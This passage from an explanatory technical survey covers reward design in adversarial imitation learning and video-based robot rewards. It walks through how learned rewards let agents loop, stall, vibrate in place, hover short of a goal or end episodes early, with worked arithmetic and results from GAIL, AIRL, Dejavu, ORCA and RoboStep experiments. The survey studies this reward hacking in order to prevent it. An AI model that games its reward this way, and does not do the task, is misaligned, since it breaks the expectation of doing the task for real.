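This is good evidence that the correction removes an undeserved advantage, but weaker evidence that it stops agents from looping, because the designer wants longer episodes in all five tasks. The Kuka experiment remains the more direct test for tasks that an agent should finish, but it covers only one arm and two tasks.

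### What the moment of ending gives away

The maintainers of the imitation library accept that the correction removes the bias, but their objection to informative endings still stands. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, it ends when the car reaches the top. In either task, an agent only needs to know whether ending is good or bad.

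The correction gives the agent this information. Even a discriminator that has learned nothing about balancing or driving, and outputs 1/2 for every ordinary step, will still give the absorbing state a low score in CartPole, where good recordings don't end in a fall, and a high score in MountainCar, where they end in success. The agent could then do well on both tasks after learning only whether the demonstrations ended. According to the documentation, the correction "merely ensures that different algorithms are all able to equally exploit" the leak.

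This is mainly an objection to using such tasks as tests. Someone who only wants the Kuka arm to reach a block has no reason to keep the algorithm from using the fact that the recordings stop there. But the maintainers argue that real tasks seldom end so informatively, so a score that depends on such an ending predicts little about performance elsewhere. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents the learned reward as a possible fix but also recommends fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms. *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduces the library, also advises against variable-length episodes because they have confounded earlier evaluations.

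The library's default error for episodes of varying length applies not only to GAIL but also to AIRL, a related method, and to an algorithm that learns a reward from people's comparisons of behaviour. Behavioural cloning escapes the check because it learns from individual steps and cannot exploit the length of an episode. Users can override the error with a setting, and the documentation lists three cases in which that may be reasonable:

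- The user is studying the bias itself. Freire and colleagues' three-state tests are an example, since an episode that could not end early would not reveal it.
- The user only wants to check that the code still runs.
- The ending is trivial compared with the task, as when an episode stops if a robot falls over but the robot is supposed to solve a Rubik's cube. The maintainers ask that users then disclose the leak prominently.

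They do not officially support training with the override and say they will not tune their algorithms for it, because better scores there "would not represent real progress".

### What a fixed length removes and what it leaves

The maintainers point users who need fixed-length tasks to seals, a sister project that adapts common benchmarks to remove side channels such as episode boundaries. For some simulated robots, this only requires turning off the rule that ends the episode early. A Hopper that falls then stays in the episode until time runs out, and the discriminator has to learn from the recordings that the demonstrator does not lie on the floor.

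Tasks with a goal need more work. One wrapper in seals' *Utilities* hides the signal that the episode has ended, then ignores the agent's actions and keeps returning a fixed observation, by default the last one before the end. This resembles Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state, but the agent and the demonstrator now actually spend time in it. If the programmer chooses a distinctive observation to return, the discriminator can recognise the ending as easily as it would from an indicator, and much of the leak comes back.

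Another wrapper joins several episodes into one long one by resetting the task whenever it ends. PavelCz (2022), in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, observed that the sudden jump to a starting state might leak information to a learned reward. The proposed change moves the jump into an extra step, which presumably leaks less, although the reset remains visible in the data.

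Fixing the episode length removes the gain from prolonging an episode, since every policy collects the same number of rewards. Suppose a wrapper pads the three-state task to ten steps, and the discriminator scores the waiting steps after the goal like any others. Under perfect imitation, the demonstrator's route then earns 6.63 and the loop earns 5.94. The loop still earns 0.69 less, as it did before padding, but that difference is now about 10% of the return, so an error in the critic is less likely to hide it.

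Whether looping is rewarded within the allotted time depends on the discriminator. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor has to fetch an object from the far end and bring it back, and its state doesn't show whether it is carrying the object. The recordings then contain every step in both directions. A robot that paces between two middle cells takes only steps the demonstrator also takes, and at D = 1/2 it gets as much reward as one that completes the task.

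A discriminator that keeps training will eventually lower the reward for pacing. Each of the eight steps makes up one eighth of the recordings, but the pacing robot spends half its time on each of two steps. D on those two steps therefore falls to 0.2 and their reward to 0.22, which gives the robot a reason to move on. A discriminator that stops training at D = 1/2 never lowers the reward, and fixing the length of the episode doesn't make up for that.

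Fixed-length episodes can make stalling harder to avoid. Orsini and colleagues used recordings of people opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The people decided when they had finished, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. An agent that opened the door in half that time had to keep acting for the other half, and the recordings might contain no suitable example. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the mismatch forced agents to make similar movements at a different speed from the demonstrator's. This might explain why, on these recordings, discriminators given only states worked better than those also given actions.

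*Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* describes a related problem, which is that the best action is unclear once an agent in a fixed-length task has reached its goal. The environment may ignore the action while the discriminator still scores it. When Orsini and colleagues used the absorbing state, they avoided this problem by entering a zero action there for both the agent and the demonstrator. A convention like this doesn't help with the door and hammer tasks, where the human demonstrators' decision to stop was part of the behaviour they recorded and the agent had no action that could copy it.

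## Rewards that can be negative: AIRL and five grid worlds

The learned reward for the absorbing state keeps the formula −log(1 − D) and changes what the agent receives after the episode. Another option is to replace the formula with log D − log(1 − D), which can be negative. In the three-state task, −log(1 − D) cannot penalize the step back to state 1 because it never falls below zero. The replacement can penalize that step and still reward steps that resemble the demonstrations. Some researchers call it unbiased for this reason, while others report that agents trained on it end their episodes as fast as they can.

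### What AIRL is for

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the formula in a method usually called AIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, so that an agent can pursue it elsewhere. GAIL's discriminator can't provide this reward, because an ideal one outputs 0.5 everywhere once imitation succeeds.

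A recovered reward may also depend too closely on the environment where the agent learned it. Suppose the robot in the corridor is rewarded for choosing "right", since the dock is to the right. If someone rewires the motors so that "right" moves the robot left, this reward leads it away from the dock. A reward for being at the dock would still lead it there.

AIRL gives the discriminator a structure from which one can read off such a reward:

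D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and f is a learned function with two parts:

f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward term is g. The rest is potential-based shaping with h as the potential, and it absorbs shaping that would otherwise end up in g. Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π(a|s), the policy's reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

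Fu and colleagues showed that at the optimum, f equals the log-probability of the action under the demonstrator's policy. A policy that matches the demonstrator therefore earns zero on every step. If the environment is deterministic and both the true reward and g depend only on the state, then g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

The constant in g is harmless when all episodes are equally long, but when their lengths differ, a constant reward per step causes survival and termination bias. The shaping term's contributions cancel around a loop, so shaping doesn't prevent loops, and whether a loop's total reward is positive depends on g − log π.

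Most later comparisons use only AIRL's formula and apply it to an ordinary discriminator. This seems to reduce performance little when the goal is only imitation. Orsini and colleagues found that the shaping term hardly affected performance and that including log π in the discriminator hurt it, mainly because this worked badly with an algorithm that reuses old experience. They add that Fu and colleagues designed both features for transferring rewards, which the Orsini study did not test.

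### Negative on average until imitation is perfect

Kostrikov and colleagues object that this reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained policy from the demonstrations, so agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating. They also ran AIRL's discriminator inside their own algorithm, with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They present the learning curves as evidence that AIRL needs this learned reward too, but give no scores in the text.

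The problem isn't confined to the start of training. As Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain, an ideal discriminator's raw output for a step is log(q/p), where q is the share of the demonstrator's steps that are of that kind and p is the share of the policy's. This raw output is the AIRL reward. Its average over the policy's own steps is

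Σ p · log(q/p),

which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the demonstrator. A divergence is never below zero, so the average reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two match exactly.

Chirra and colleagues measured these log-ratios while training agents with two other reward formulas on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. A large fraction were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. Individual steps can still earn positive rewards, and a policy will gain by staying if it finds enough of them before it learns to quit.

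### The argument that the formula is neutral

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara's *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* defends the formula using the oracle discriminator described earlier, which recognises the demonstrator's action in every state. An agent one step from the end of the task can take the demonstrated action and finish, or it can take a wrong action, undo it with a demonstrated one and repeat this for ever.

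With a positive formula, finishing earns the oracle's fixed reward R, and looping earns it on every second step, starting with the next one:

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

The loop is worthwhile when γ/(1 − γ²) is at least 1, or equivalently when γ is at least 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 49.7R.

With log D − log(1 − D), which is symmetric around zero, the oracle charges R for a wrong action. Looping then earns

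−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ),

which is negative for every γ, so finishing is always better. Jena and colleagues make a similar argument about termination. An agent that ends the episode with a wrong action receives −R on a step where the demonstrator receives +R, so it gains nothing by quitting.

### Five grid worlds

They tested this on five small grid worlds, using 1,000 recordings of about ten steps each from a trained agent. In two of the worlds, Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent succeeds or runs out of time. The agent has to walk to a goal in both, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key and unlock a door on the way.

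The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four coloured doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift the agent must cross a room containing lava, and touching the lava ends the episode.

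Jena and colleagues trained three agents per method and recorded 20 episodes from each, so every success rate below is out of 60 episodes. In the rows marked "untrained", a constant D of 0.5 replaces the discriminator, and the agent learns nothing from the recordings.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
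| −log(1 − D), untrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, untrained | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive reward fails almost completely, and episodes under it always run to the time limit. This is more direct evidence of stalling than the Kuka experiment, because Kostrikov and colleagues did not describe what the failing arm did.

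An agent trained with a constant penalty of 0.693 per step solves Empty every time, so success there is no evidence of imitation. On GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 0.25 for this agent in their text but 0.38 in their table. They explain the 0.25 by saying that the agent heads for the nearest door, which is red one time in four. On RedBlueDoors the agent never succeeds, presumably because going straight to the blue door is quicker.

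The absorbing-state method scores 0.26 on GoToDoor, about what an agent would get by opening doors regardless of colour. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single absorbing state, which means the discriminator can't distinguish one ending from another. The earlier arithmetic supports this explanation. If finishing is worth about 69 and the last step only 0.693, choosing the right door affects about 1% of the return. But the method also reached only 0.83 on DoorKey, where only reaching the goal ends the episode early, so something else must also have lowered its score. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which learned only from fresh rollouts, and found it slow to train.

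The neutral formula beat log D by only two episodes out of 60 on GoToDoor, about five on RedBlueDoors and about seven on DistShift. With three training runs per method, this is modest evidence, though all three differences favor the neutral formula. Log D also produced shorter episodes on GoToDoor, as one would expect from an agent that sometimes ends the episode by the quickest available route.

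None of this answers Kostrikov and colleagues' objection, which is about tasks in which the agent should keep going. In all five grid worlds the agent should finish quickly, so a bias towards ending episodes does limited harm.

### Where the proof breaks down

The proof that looping never pays depends on each wrong action being followed by only one demonstrated action. Suppose instead that a robot is pushing a ball up a ramp, and that letting go near the top makes the ball roll back two positions. The robot loses R once and then earns R twice on the way back up. Repeating this for ever is worth

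(−1 + γ + γ²)R/(1 − γ³),

or 32.7R at γ = 0.99, against R for finishing. The loop pays whenever γ is at least about 0.811. It pays even better when one mistake sets the robot back further, because the robot then has more demonstrated steps to repeat.

Jena and colleagues also assume that each state has only one demonstrated action. This does not hold for the robot that fetches an object in the corridor. Its recordings contain moves in both directions, so pacing between two middle cells earns +R on every step.

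The termination argument has a different gap. It compares quitting with what the demonstrator would earn, but a learner can't yet act like the demonstrator. If it picks the demonstrated action on 40% of its steps, it averages −0.2R per step. Continuing forever at that rate gives a return of −20R, while quitting immediately with a wrong action gives −R.

Unlike the oracle, real discriminators are not symmetric. An ideal discriminator, trained on rollouts that include the slip on the ramp, gives that step a D of 0 because it never occurs in the recordings. The reward for the step is then minus infinity, so no loop containing the slip can have a positive total reward. In practice, programs often limit extreme rewards. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, clips the reward for each token of a language model's output to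 between −β and β. If the discriminator's outputs are extreme enough to reach both limits, its rewards are symmetric, like the oracle's +R and −R.

### How retraining lowers the reward for repeated steps

The oracle is also fixed, whereas AIRL's discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour. As with the pacing robot earlier, retraining lowers the reward for over-used steps, but whether the reward falls far enough depends on the formula. Suppose the robot completes its errand of eight different steps but spends eight extra steps pacing between two middle cells. Each of the two paced moves accounts for five of its 16 steps, and each of the other six moves accounts for one.

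An ideal discriminator that has trained on this behaviour outputs D = 2/7 for the paced moves and D = 2/3 for the others. The rewards, without discounting, are:

| Reward | Each paced move | Each other move | Total for eight extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | −0.92 | 0.69 | −7.33 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.34 | 1.10 | +2.69 |

Only the neutral formula stops pacing from increasing the return. Under −log(1 − D), the extra steps still add to it, and the robot has to pace much more before the other moves become attractive enough to change its behaviour.

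Retraining also ends the loop on the ramp. Suppose the whole task is three pushes and the ball rolls back from the third position to the first. Each of the two repeated pushes then makes up a third of the policy's steps, however many times it loops. Each also makes up a third of the demonstrator's steps, so its reward falls from R to log 1, which is zero. The slip is still penalized, so looping lowers the total reward.

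This protection works only if the discriminator keeps up with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained and its reward open to exploitation. Its remedies include several discriminator updates per policy step and stored examples from earlier rollouts. In a large store, however, a new loop makes up only a small part of the examples, so its reward falls more slowly.

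Frequent retraining has its own drawback, because the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes unstable performance to this, and reports that rewards varied widely between rollouts even when the policy was held fixed.

### Comparing formulas on robots that should keep going

In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li ran the test missing from the grid worlds by training agents on six simulated control tasks with eight reward formulas. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from recent rollouts. The table shows four of the formulas, with returns scaled so that the demonstrator scores about 1. In the first four tasks, a fall ends the episode, while in HalfCheetah and Reacher every episode has the same length.

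| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.101 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 0.966 | 1.101 | 0.913 |
| log D | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.020 | 1.104 | 0.887 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.324 | 1.105 | 0.912 |
| exp(D) | −0.008 | 0.562 | 0.243 | 0.698 | 1.107 | 0.913 |

On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the supposedly neutral reward scores the same as log D to three decimal places. On the two fixed-length tasks, all four formulas work. This pattern is hard to explain except by termination bias.

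The results also depend on the algorithm. With TD3, which also learns from stored experience, the neutral formula succeeded on BipedalWalker, while log D still failed. This fits the idea that the difficulty with the neutral reward is getting through early training, whereas log D can never make continuing an episode worthwhile.

Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine, but their tasks are a weak test of this. Only BipedalWalker can end in success, when the robot reaches the far end of its course, and −log(1 − D) still did well there. In the other five tasks, reaching a goal never ends the episode, so an agent has no reason to delay reaching it. The poor results for exp(D), which always lies between 1 and 2.72, are more informative. They show that a positive reward isn't enough on its own if even the step that looks least like the demonstrations earns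 more than a third of the maximum.

The differences between reward formulas are smaller once the absorbing state removes the advantage of a convenient reward sign. In Orsini and colleagues' study, the AIRL formula then did best on every task where a trained agent supplied the recordings, with log D only marginally behind. On the two tasks with human recordings, −log(1 − D) did best. They suggest that this is because it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is never larger than log 2, while the AIRL formula minimises a divergence that can be infinite if the policy does anything the demonstrator never does. People's recordings may be impossible to match exactly, so a bounded penalty could be easier to learn from, though two tasks are too few to settle this.

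### A formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues let a language model look for a better formula. GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly combined existing reward functions into new ones, and the program trained a policy with each candidate and kept those whose behaviour came closest to the demonstrator's. After 200 candidates, all tested on the simplified Space Invaders, the best was

0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1],

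where x is the discriminator's raw output. On that game it reduced the distance from the demonstrator's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the formulas the search started from. It also beat the older formulas on two other simple games. There AIRL did poorly, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to mostly negative rewards that encourage agents to end the game.

The new formula equals D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). It gives 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.889 at D = 0.9. The reward is therefore still positive, but it is almost zero for unconvincing steps.

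This stops the robot arm from creeping towards its block at D = 0.1, since creeping for ever now earns 0.12, while copying the ten-step demonstration at D = 0.5 earns 2.39. But it doesn't remove the loop in the three-state task, where the demonstrator's route earns 0.78 and one extra loop raises that to 1.01. The search was not set up to expose this flaw, because losing ends the episode in the games, so staying in is good play, and Chirra and colleagues fixed the episode length in their robot tasks.

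### Shifting the reward up or down

Designers can also keep a learned reward and shift its zero point. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, train simulated drivers with AIRL. An episode ends for a car when it crashes or leaves the road, so a mostly negative reward encourages crashing. In earlier work they added 5 to every reward. They found this unsatisfactory because a better discriminator gives lower rewards, so with a fixed constant, drivers trained against it have less incentive to stay on the road.

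They now recalculate the constant each training round so that the average reward matches a chosen target. For an existing driver model, this reduced the collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The average error in a vehicle's final position fell slightly on the first set, from 7.86 to 7.79 metres, but rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres on the second.

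Konstantinidis and colleagues write that adding a constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best under the discriminator. That would be true if every episode had the same length, but here lengths vary, so the constant is a bonus for staying in the episode. In their tests, drivers crashed less as the target was raised, and at first they also followed the recordings more closely. Once the target passed a certain value, 9 on the first set of recordings, the position error grew again.

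Scherer and colleagues shift their reward the other way. In their robot tasks, the absorbing state follows success, so a positive reward would encourage the robot to delay finishing. They subtract the largest reward found in the demonstrations and set any value still above zero to zero. The full method raised the success rate on a threading task from 14% to 92%, but it changes much more than the reward's sign, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shift alone.

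Both groups use what they know about the task to choose the direction of the shift. A car's episode ends early only when the car fails, while a robot arm's episode ends early only when the arm succeeds. A GoToDoor episode can end early in success or failure, so no constant shift suits it. A large bonus per step would keep the agent from opening any door, and a large penalty would send it to the nearest one.

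## Robots rewarded for looking like a recorded video

A resemblance reward can be computed without a discriminator. If the demonstration is a video, a program can compare the robot's current camera image with frames of the recording and reward a close match. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The program usually measures likeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

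The program also needs a rule for choosing which video frame to compare with the robot's movement. The simplest rule is to use the frame from the same moment in the video. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) used this rule in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip from one video. A network learned from human ratings to score, from 1 to 5, how closely the robot's movement resembled the video at each moment. The score never falls below 1, but stalling doesn't help the robot, because the episode has a fixed length and the video keeps playing. The robot managed two backflips in eight seconds, as many as the robot in the video. But if a robot moves more slowly than the demonstrator, this rule compares it with the wrong frames.

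Other systems match the robot's current view to the most similar frame in the video, so the robot can set its own pace. But scoring one frame at a time ignores which frames came before and whether the robot is making progress. Similarity scores can also miss real progress. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a successful robot's view may differ from the recording because the camera has moved, something blocks the view, or the task has several acceptable end states.

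### Dejavu and a recording that waits

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its weights stay fixed. A small second network learns to correct its movements with the help of a bank of earlier episodes, so the demonstrator here is the robot itself on previous attempts, including a few failed ones. Each training step works as follows:

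1. The system searches the bank for a past moment whose image resembles the current one.
2. The small network receives that moment and the action taken then, and adds a correction to the model's proposed movement.
3. The robot moves, and its reward is the cosine similarity between its new image and the image that came next in the recorded episode.

This is meant to reward the robot for doing what came next in the video. But consecutive frames look almost alike, so a robot that stays put still matches the next frame well. Because its view hasn't changed, the search keeps returning much the same moment instead of moving on to later ones. Wu and colleagues describe the robot finding a similar-looking pose and then "vibrating in place" to exploit this.

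For example, suppose a gripper is five moves from the end of its task, and its reward after each move is the similarity between the current image and the last frame of the recording. The similarity starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each move. The episode ends when it reaches 1.0, and the discount factor is 0.98, as in Dejavu. A gripper that finishes directly gets a total discounted reward of 3.82, while one that stops at 0.9 and hovers there forever gets 44.4. Even two steps of hovering bring more reward than the final move.

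Now suppose the robot earns only the increase in similarity, and nothing when similarity stays the same or falls. Finishing then returns 0.48 and hovering 0.39, so hovering no longer pays. But the gripper can also back off from 0.9 to 0.8, return to 0.9 and repeat this for ever:

| Reward per step | Finish | Hover at 0.9 | Swing between 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3.82 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
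| Increases only | 0.48 | 0.39 | 2.67 |
| Increases minus decreases | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

When only positive progress counts, a robot gets more than five times as much reward for swinging back and forth as for finishing the task. The bicycle's bonus had the same flaw. The remedy, as in potential-based shaping, is to subtract reward when the robot loses progress.

The plain difference in the last row can still reward stalling, because it leaves out the discount factor that shaping theory requires. Suppose the gripper has reached a similarity of 0.9 with a bad grip. It has to let go, which drops the similarity to 0.3, and then climb evenly to 1.0 over 20 steps. It loses 0.6 at once and regains 0.7 later, but discounting reduces that 0.7 to 0.57, so staying put earns more reward. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of incentive a "semantic trap" in *Robo-Dopamine* and use the properly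 discounted form instead. Their full system raised a policy from near zero to 95% success in about an hour on a real robot, though it also relied on a progress model trained on 3,400 hours of video.

The progress score must also fall when the robot has a setback. *Event2Reward* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should put two coffee pots on a stove but drops one behind it. If the score stays high afterward, even a correct shaping formula will not penalize the drop.

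### Dejavu's corrected reward

Wu and colleagues kept the similarity reward at a low weight and added four terms. Let a be the similarity between the robot's new image and the recorded next frame, and s the similarity between the robot's new and old images, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Progress p is a minus the similarity between the robot's old image and the recorded frame it was matched with. The shortfall n is the amount by which p falls below 0.005, or zero if it doesn't. The reward is

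0.1a + 20·max(p, 0) + 0.3(1 − s) − 20·a·n·s − 0.01,

capped at 1 and −1.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Exploit it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, 20·max(p, 0) | A better match than one step earlier | Holding a pose that already matches |
| Motion, 0.3(1 − s) | Any change in the camera image | Freezing |
| Anti-idling, −20·a·n·s | A good match with little improvement and little change | Hovering near a matching frame |
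| Time, −0.01 | Every step | Taking needlessly long |

When a robot stands completely still (p = 0 and s = 1), the anti-idling penalty is 20 × a × 0.005, or 0.1a, which exactly cancels the similarity reward and leaves only the time penalty. The time penalty alone could not offset the similarity reward, which is nine times as large at a similarity of 0.9. The motion term discourages idling less effectively because it rewards any movement, including vibration.

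The anti-idling penalty grows when p is negative, so it also penalizes moving away from the target, but not always enough to stop the robot from gaining reward by moving away and back. Suppose the target frame stays fixed and the robot trembles between similarities of 0.90 and 0.91 to it, with a similarity of 0.99 between consecutive images. Each move closer earns 0.284 and each move away loses 0.184, a net gain of about 0.10 per pair. At Dejavu's discount factor, trembling forever earns a total of about 2.6, whereas a final move from 0.9 to 1.0 earns 1, the most the cap allows. The formula has no separate reward for success that could make finishing the better option.

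The cap also lets the robot gain reward from a larger loop. Without the cap, a sudden jump back from 0.90 to 0.70 would lose about 2.2, but the cap limits the loss to 1. Advancing again in five moves of 0.04 gains 4.4, so the net gain per round is about 3.4 before discounting.

In practice these sums aren't guaranteed, because Dejavu retrieves a new pair of frames at every step. The second network can also make only limited corrections, so the original model still determines most of the movement. The calculation shows that the formula doesn't rule out loops, but it doesn't show that training would produce them.

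### What the LIBERO ablations measured

Wu and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions, using OpenVLA as the fixed base model. The step counts below cover only successful episodes, and an episode could last at most 320 steps. "Long" is the group of tasks with the most stages.

| Version | Success, all tasks | Steps, all tasks | Success, Long | Steps, Long |
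|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 76.5% | 160.2 | 53.7% | 275.9 |
| Reward for success only | 81.7% | 161.3 | 66.8% | 270.9 |
| Without anti-idling | 86.2% | 167.4 | 75.4% | 280.2 |
| Full reward | 86.5% | 158.2 | 75.7% | 264.3 |

Removing the anti-idling penalty lowered the success rate by only 0.3 points, less than the gap between the two figures Wu and colleagues report for the full system (86.5% here and 87.0% in their main comparison). The effect on speed was clearer, with successful episodes taking about 9 more steps on average and 16 more on the Long tasks. In three of the four groups, the robot without the penalty was slower than OpenVLA alone. It seems to have wasted steps but still finished, since stalling until time ran out would have lowered the success rate.

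The overall step counts understate how much the full reward reduced the number of steps. They match an average weighted by the number of successes, and OpenVLA alone succeeds less often on the Long tasks, so fewer of its slowest episodes enter the average. Within each group of tasks, the full system was faster than OpenVLA, so these results show no sign of the loops calculated above.

Wu and colleagues did not remove the progress, motion and time terms one at a time or report a run with the plain similarity reward, so their ablations can't be used to estimate how often a robot would vibrate in place without the correction. The evidence that idling occurred is a plot of one episode in which the robot idles near a good view, and their advice to raise the anti-idling weight if a policy learns to idle.

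### Matching whole sequences

Another approach compares the robot's whole episode with the whole recording. Optimal transport pairs the frames of the two sequences so that the total difference between paired frames is as small as possible, with every frame carrying equal weight. Each robot frame's reward is minus the total difference across its pairings. A robot that stays at one frame matches much of the recording badly, so it loses reward.

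Under plain optimal transport, the order of the frames does not affect the reward. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a demonstrator who waits in one state and then moves to a second. A robot that moves to the second state and comes back gets the same reward as one that copies the demonstrator. The paper's method, TemporalOT, matches frames only if they occur at about the same time in both sequences, and it compares short runs of frames instead of single images. On nine simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, it succeeded in 61.1% of episodes on average, compared with 27.8% for plain optimal transport.

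A reward that ignores order can also lead a robot to skip a stage. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm trained to put a basketball in a basket. The arm swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket, because the later images still resembled the recording. When the researchers rewarded the arm only for matching the early part of the video, the same method quickly taught it to grasp the ball.

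Their remedy is to start with a low discount factor, so that later frames hardly count, and raise it as the robot masters more of the recording. To measure this progress, the program matches each robot frame to the nearest recorded frame and finds the longest rising series of recorded frame numbers. A stalled robot produces the same number repeatedly, which doesn't lengthen the series. Once the robot can follow k steps, the discount factor becomes 0.2^(1/k), which is 0.85 at k = 10 and 0.98 at k = 100. The discount factor stopped rising for a while at the hard stages, such as grasping the ball, and resumed rising once the robot had learned them.

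This schedule had the best final success rate on seven of nine Meta-World tasks and beat every fixed discount factor that Liu and colleagues compared it with. In the TemporalOT experiments, which used two recordings instead of ten and moved the goal between episodes, the schedule averaged 35.9% and a fixed factor of 0.9 averaged 35.5%. The advantage of adapting the discount factor may therefore depend on the setting.

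### Getting stuck at an early stage

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, tested whether methods that account for frame order reward stalling. Dynamic time warping, an older technique, keeps the frames in order but lets any number of robot frames match one recorded frame. In a small grid world, a robot that got stuck at the second frame scored as well as one that completed the route. The same thing happened in training on a lever-pulling task.

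TemporalOT failed differently. It is designed for a robot that moves at the demonstrator's pace, so if the video speeds up or pauses, the method rewards the robot for spending equal time on each part. In another grid example, a slow robot that ran out of time scored higher than one that finished. A robot trained with TemporalOT opened a door too slowly to complete the task.

Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA, estimates how well the robot has covered all the recorded frames in order. The coverage up to frame j is the larger of its value one step earlier and P times the current coverage up to frame j − 1, where P is how well the robot's current image matches frame j, from 0 to 1. The reward is the coverage up to the second-to-last frame times the current match with the last frame. A robot that has covered the earlier frames perfectly but matches the last at 0.2 earns 0.2. If it skipped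 an earlier frame, never matching it better than 0.3, it earns at most 0.3 even when it matches the last frame perfectly.

On ten Meta-World tasks with a video that sped up partway through, ORCA averaged 0.50 of the demonstrator's return, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for plain optimal transport and 0.01 for time warping. On four simulated humanoid tasks, ORCA scored 43.3, about three times the 14.67 of plain optimal transport, the next-best method. Huey and colleagues report a 6.6-fold gain over the best frame-matching method, but they calculate it from TemporalOT's score of 6.55.

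Partial credit can still mislead the robot. In a task that required pushing a bottle with a stick, a robot trained with ORCA alone learned to push the bottle without picking up the stick, because its arm started close enough to the stick to earn some coverage. Training first with TemporalOT fixed this. ORCA is also designed to keep rewarding the robot while it stays at the last frame, which does no harm in these fixed-length episodes. If success ended the episode, the robot could cover the earlier frames and then hover just short of the last one to keep collecting reward.

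### Advancing one verified stage at a time

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out that many models that score a robot's progress learn from a frame's position in a successful video, which ties progress to elapsed time and teaches the model little about stalls or setbacks. *RoboStep* replaces the overall progress score with a list of stages. When a vision-language model judges that the robot has completed the current stage, the robot gets a one-time bonus and starts being rewarded for the next stage.

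Across 75 simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% for policies trained on the best of five visual progress scores. The comparison favours RoboStep because its rewards within each stage use exact positions from the simulator, while the progress models use only images. A fairer test used the same reward components throughout. Simulator rules determined when a stage was complete, and every policy received the stage number. On a subset of the tasks, policies succeeded 67.8% of the time when the rewards were activated one stage at a time, and 42.8% when all were active at once and the transition bonus was removed.

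Within a stage, RoboStep rewards the discounted change in progress, so the robot normally loses what it gained if it moves back. But RoboStep also caps that change, so the robot could still earn more reward than it loses by falling back suddenly and recovering slowly, as in Dejavu. At every step, a separate term scores conditions such as keeping hold of an object. If that term is positive, the robot can earn reward by holding the object and waiting.

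## Language models paid for each step that looks right

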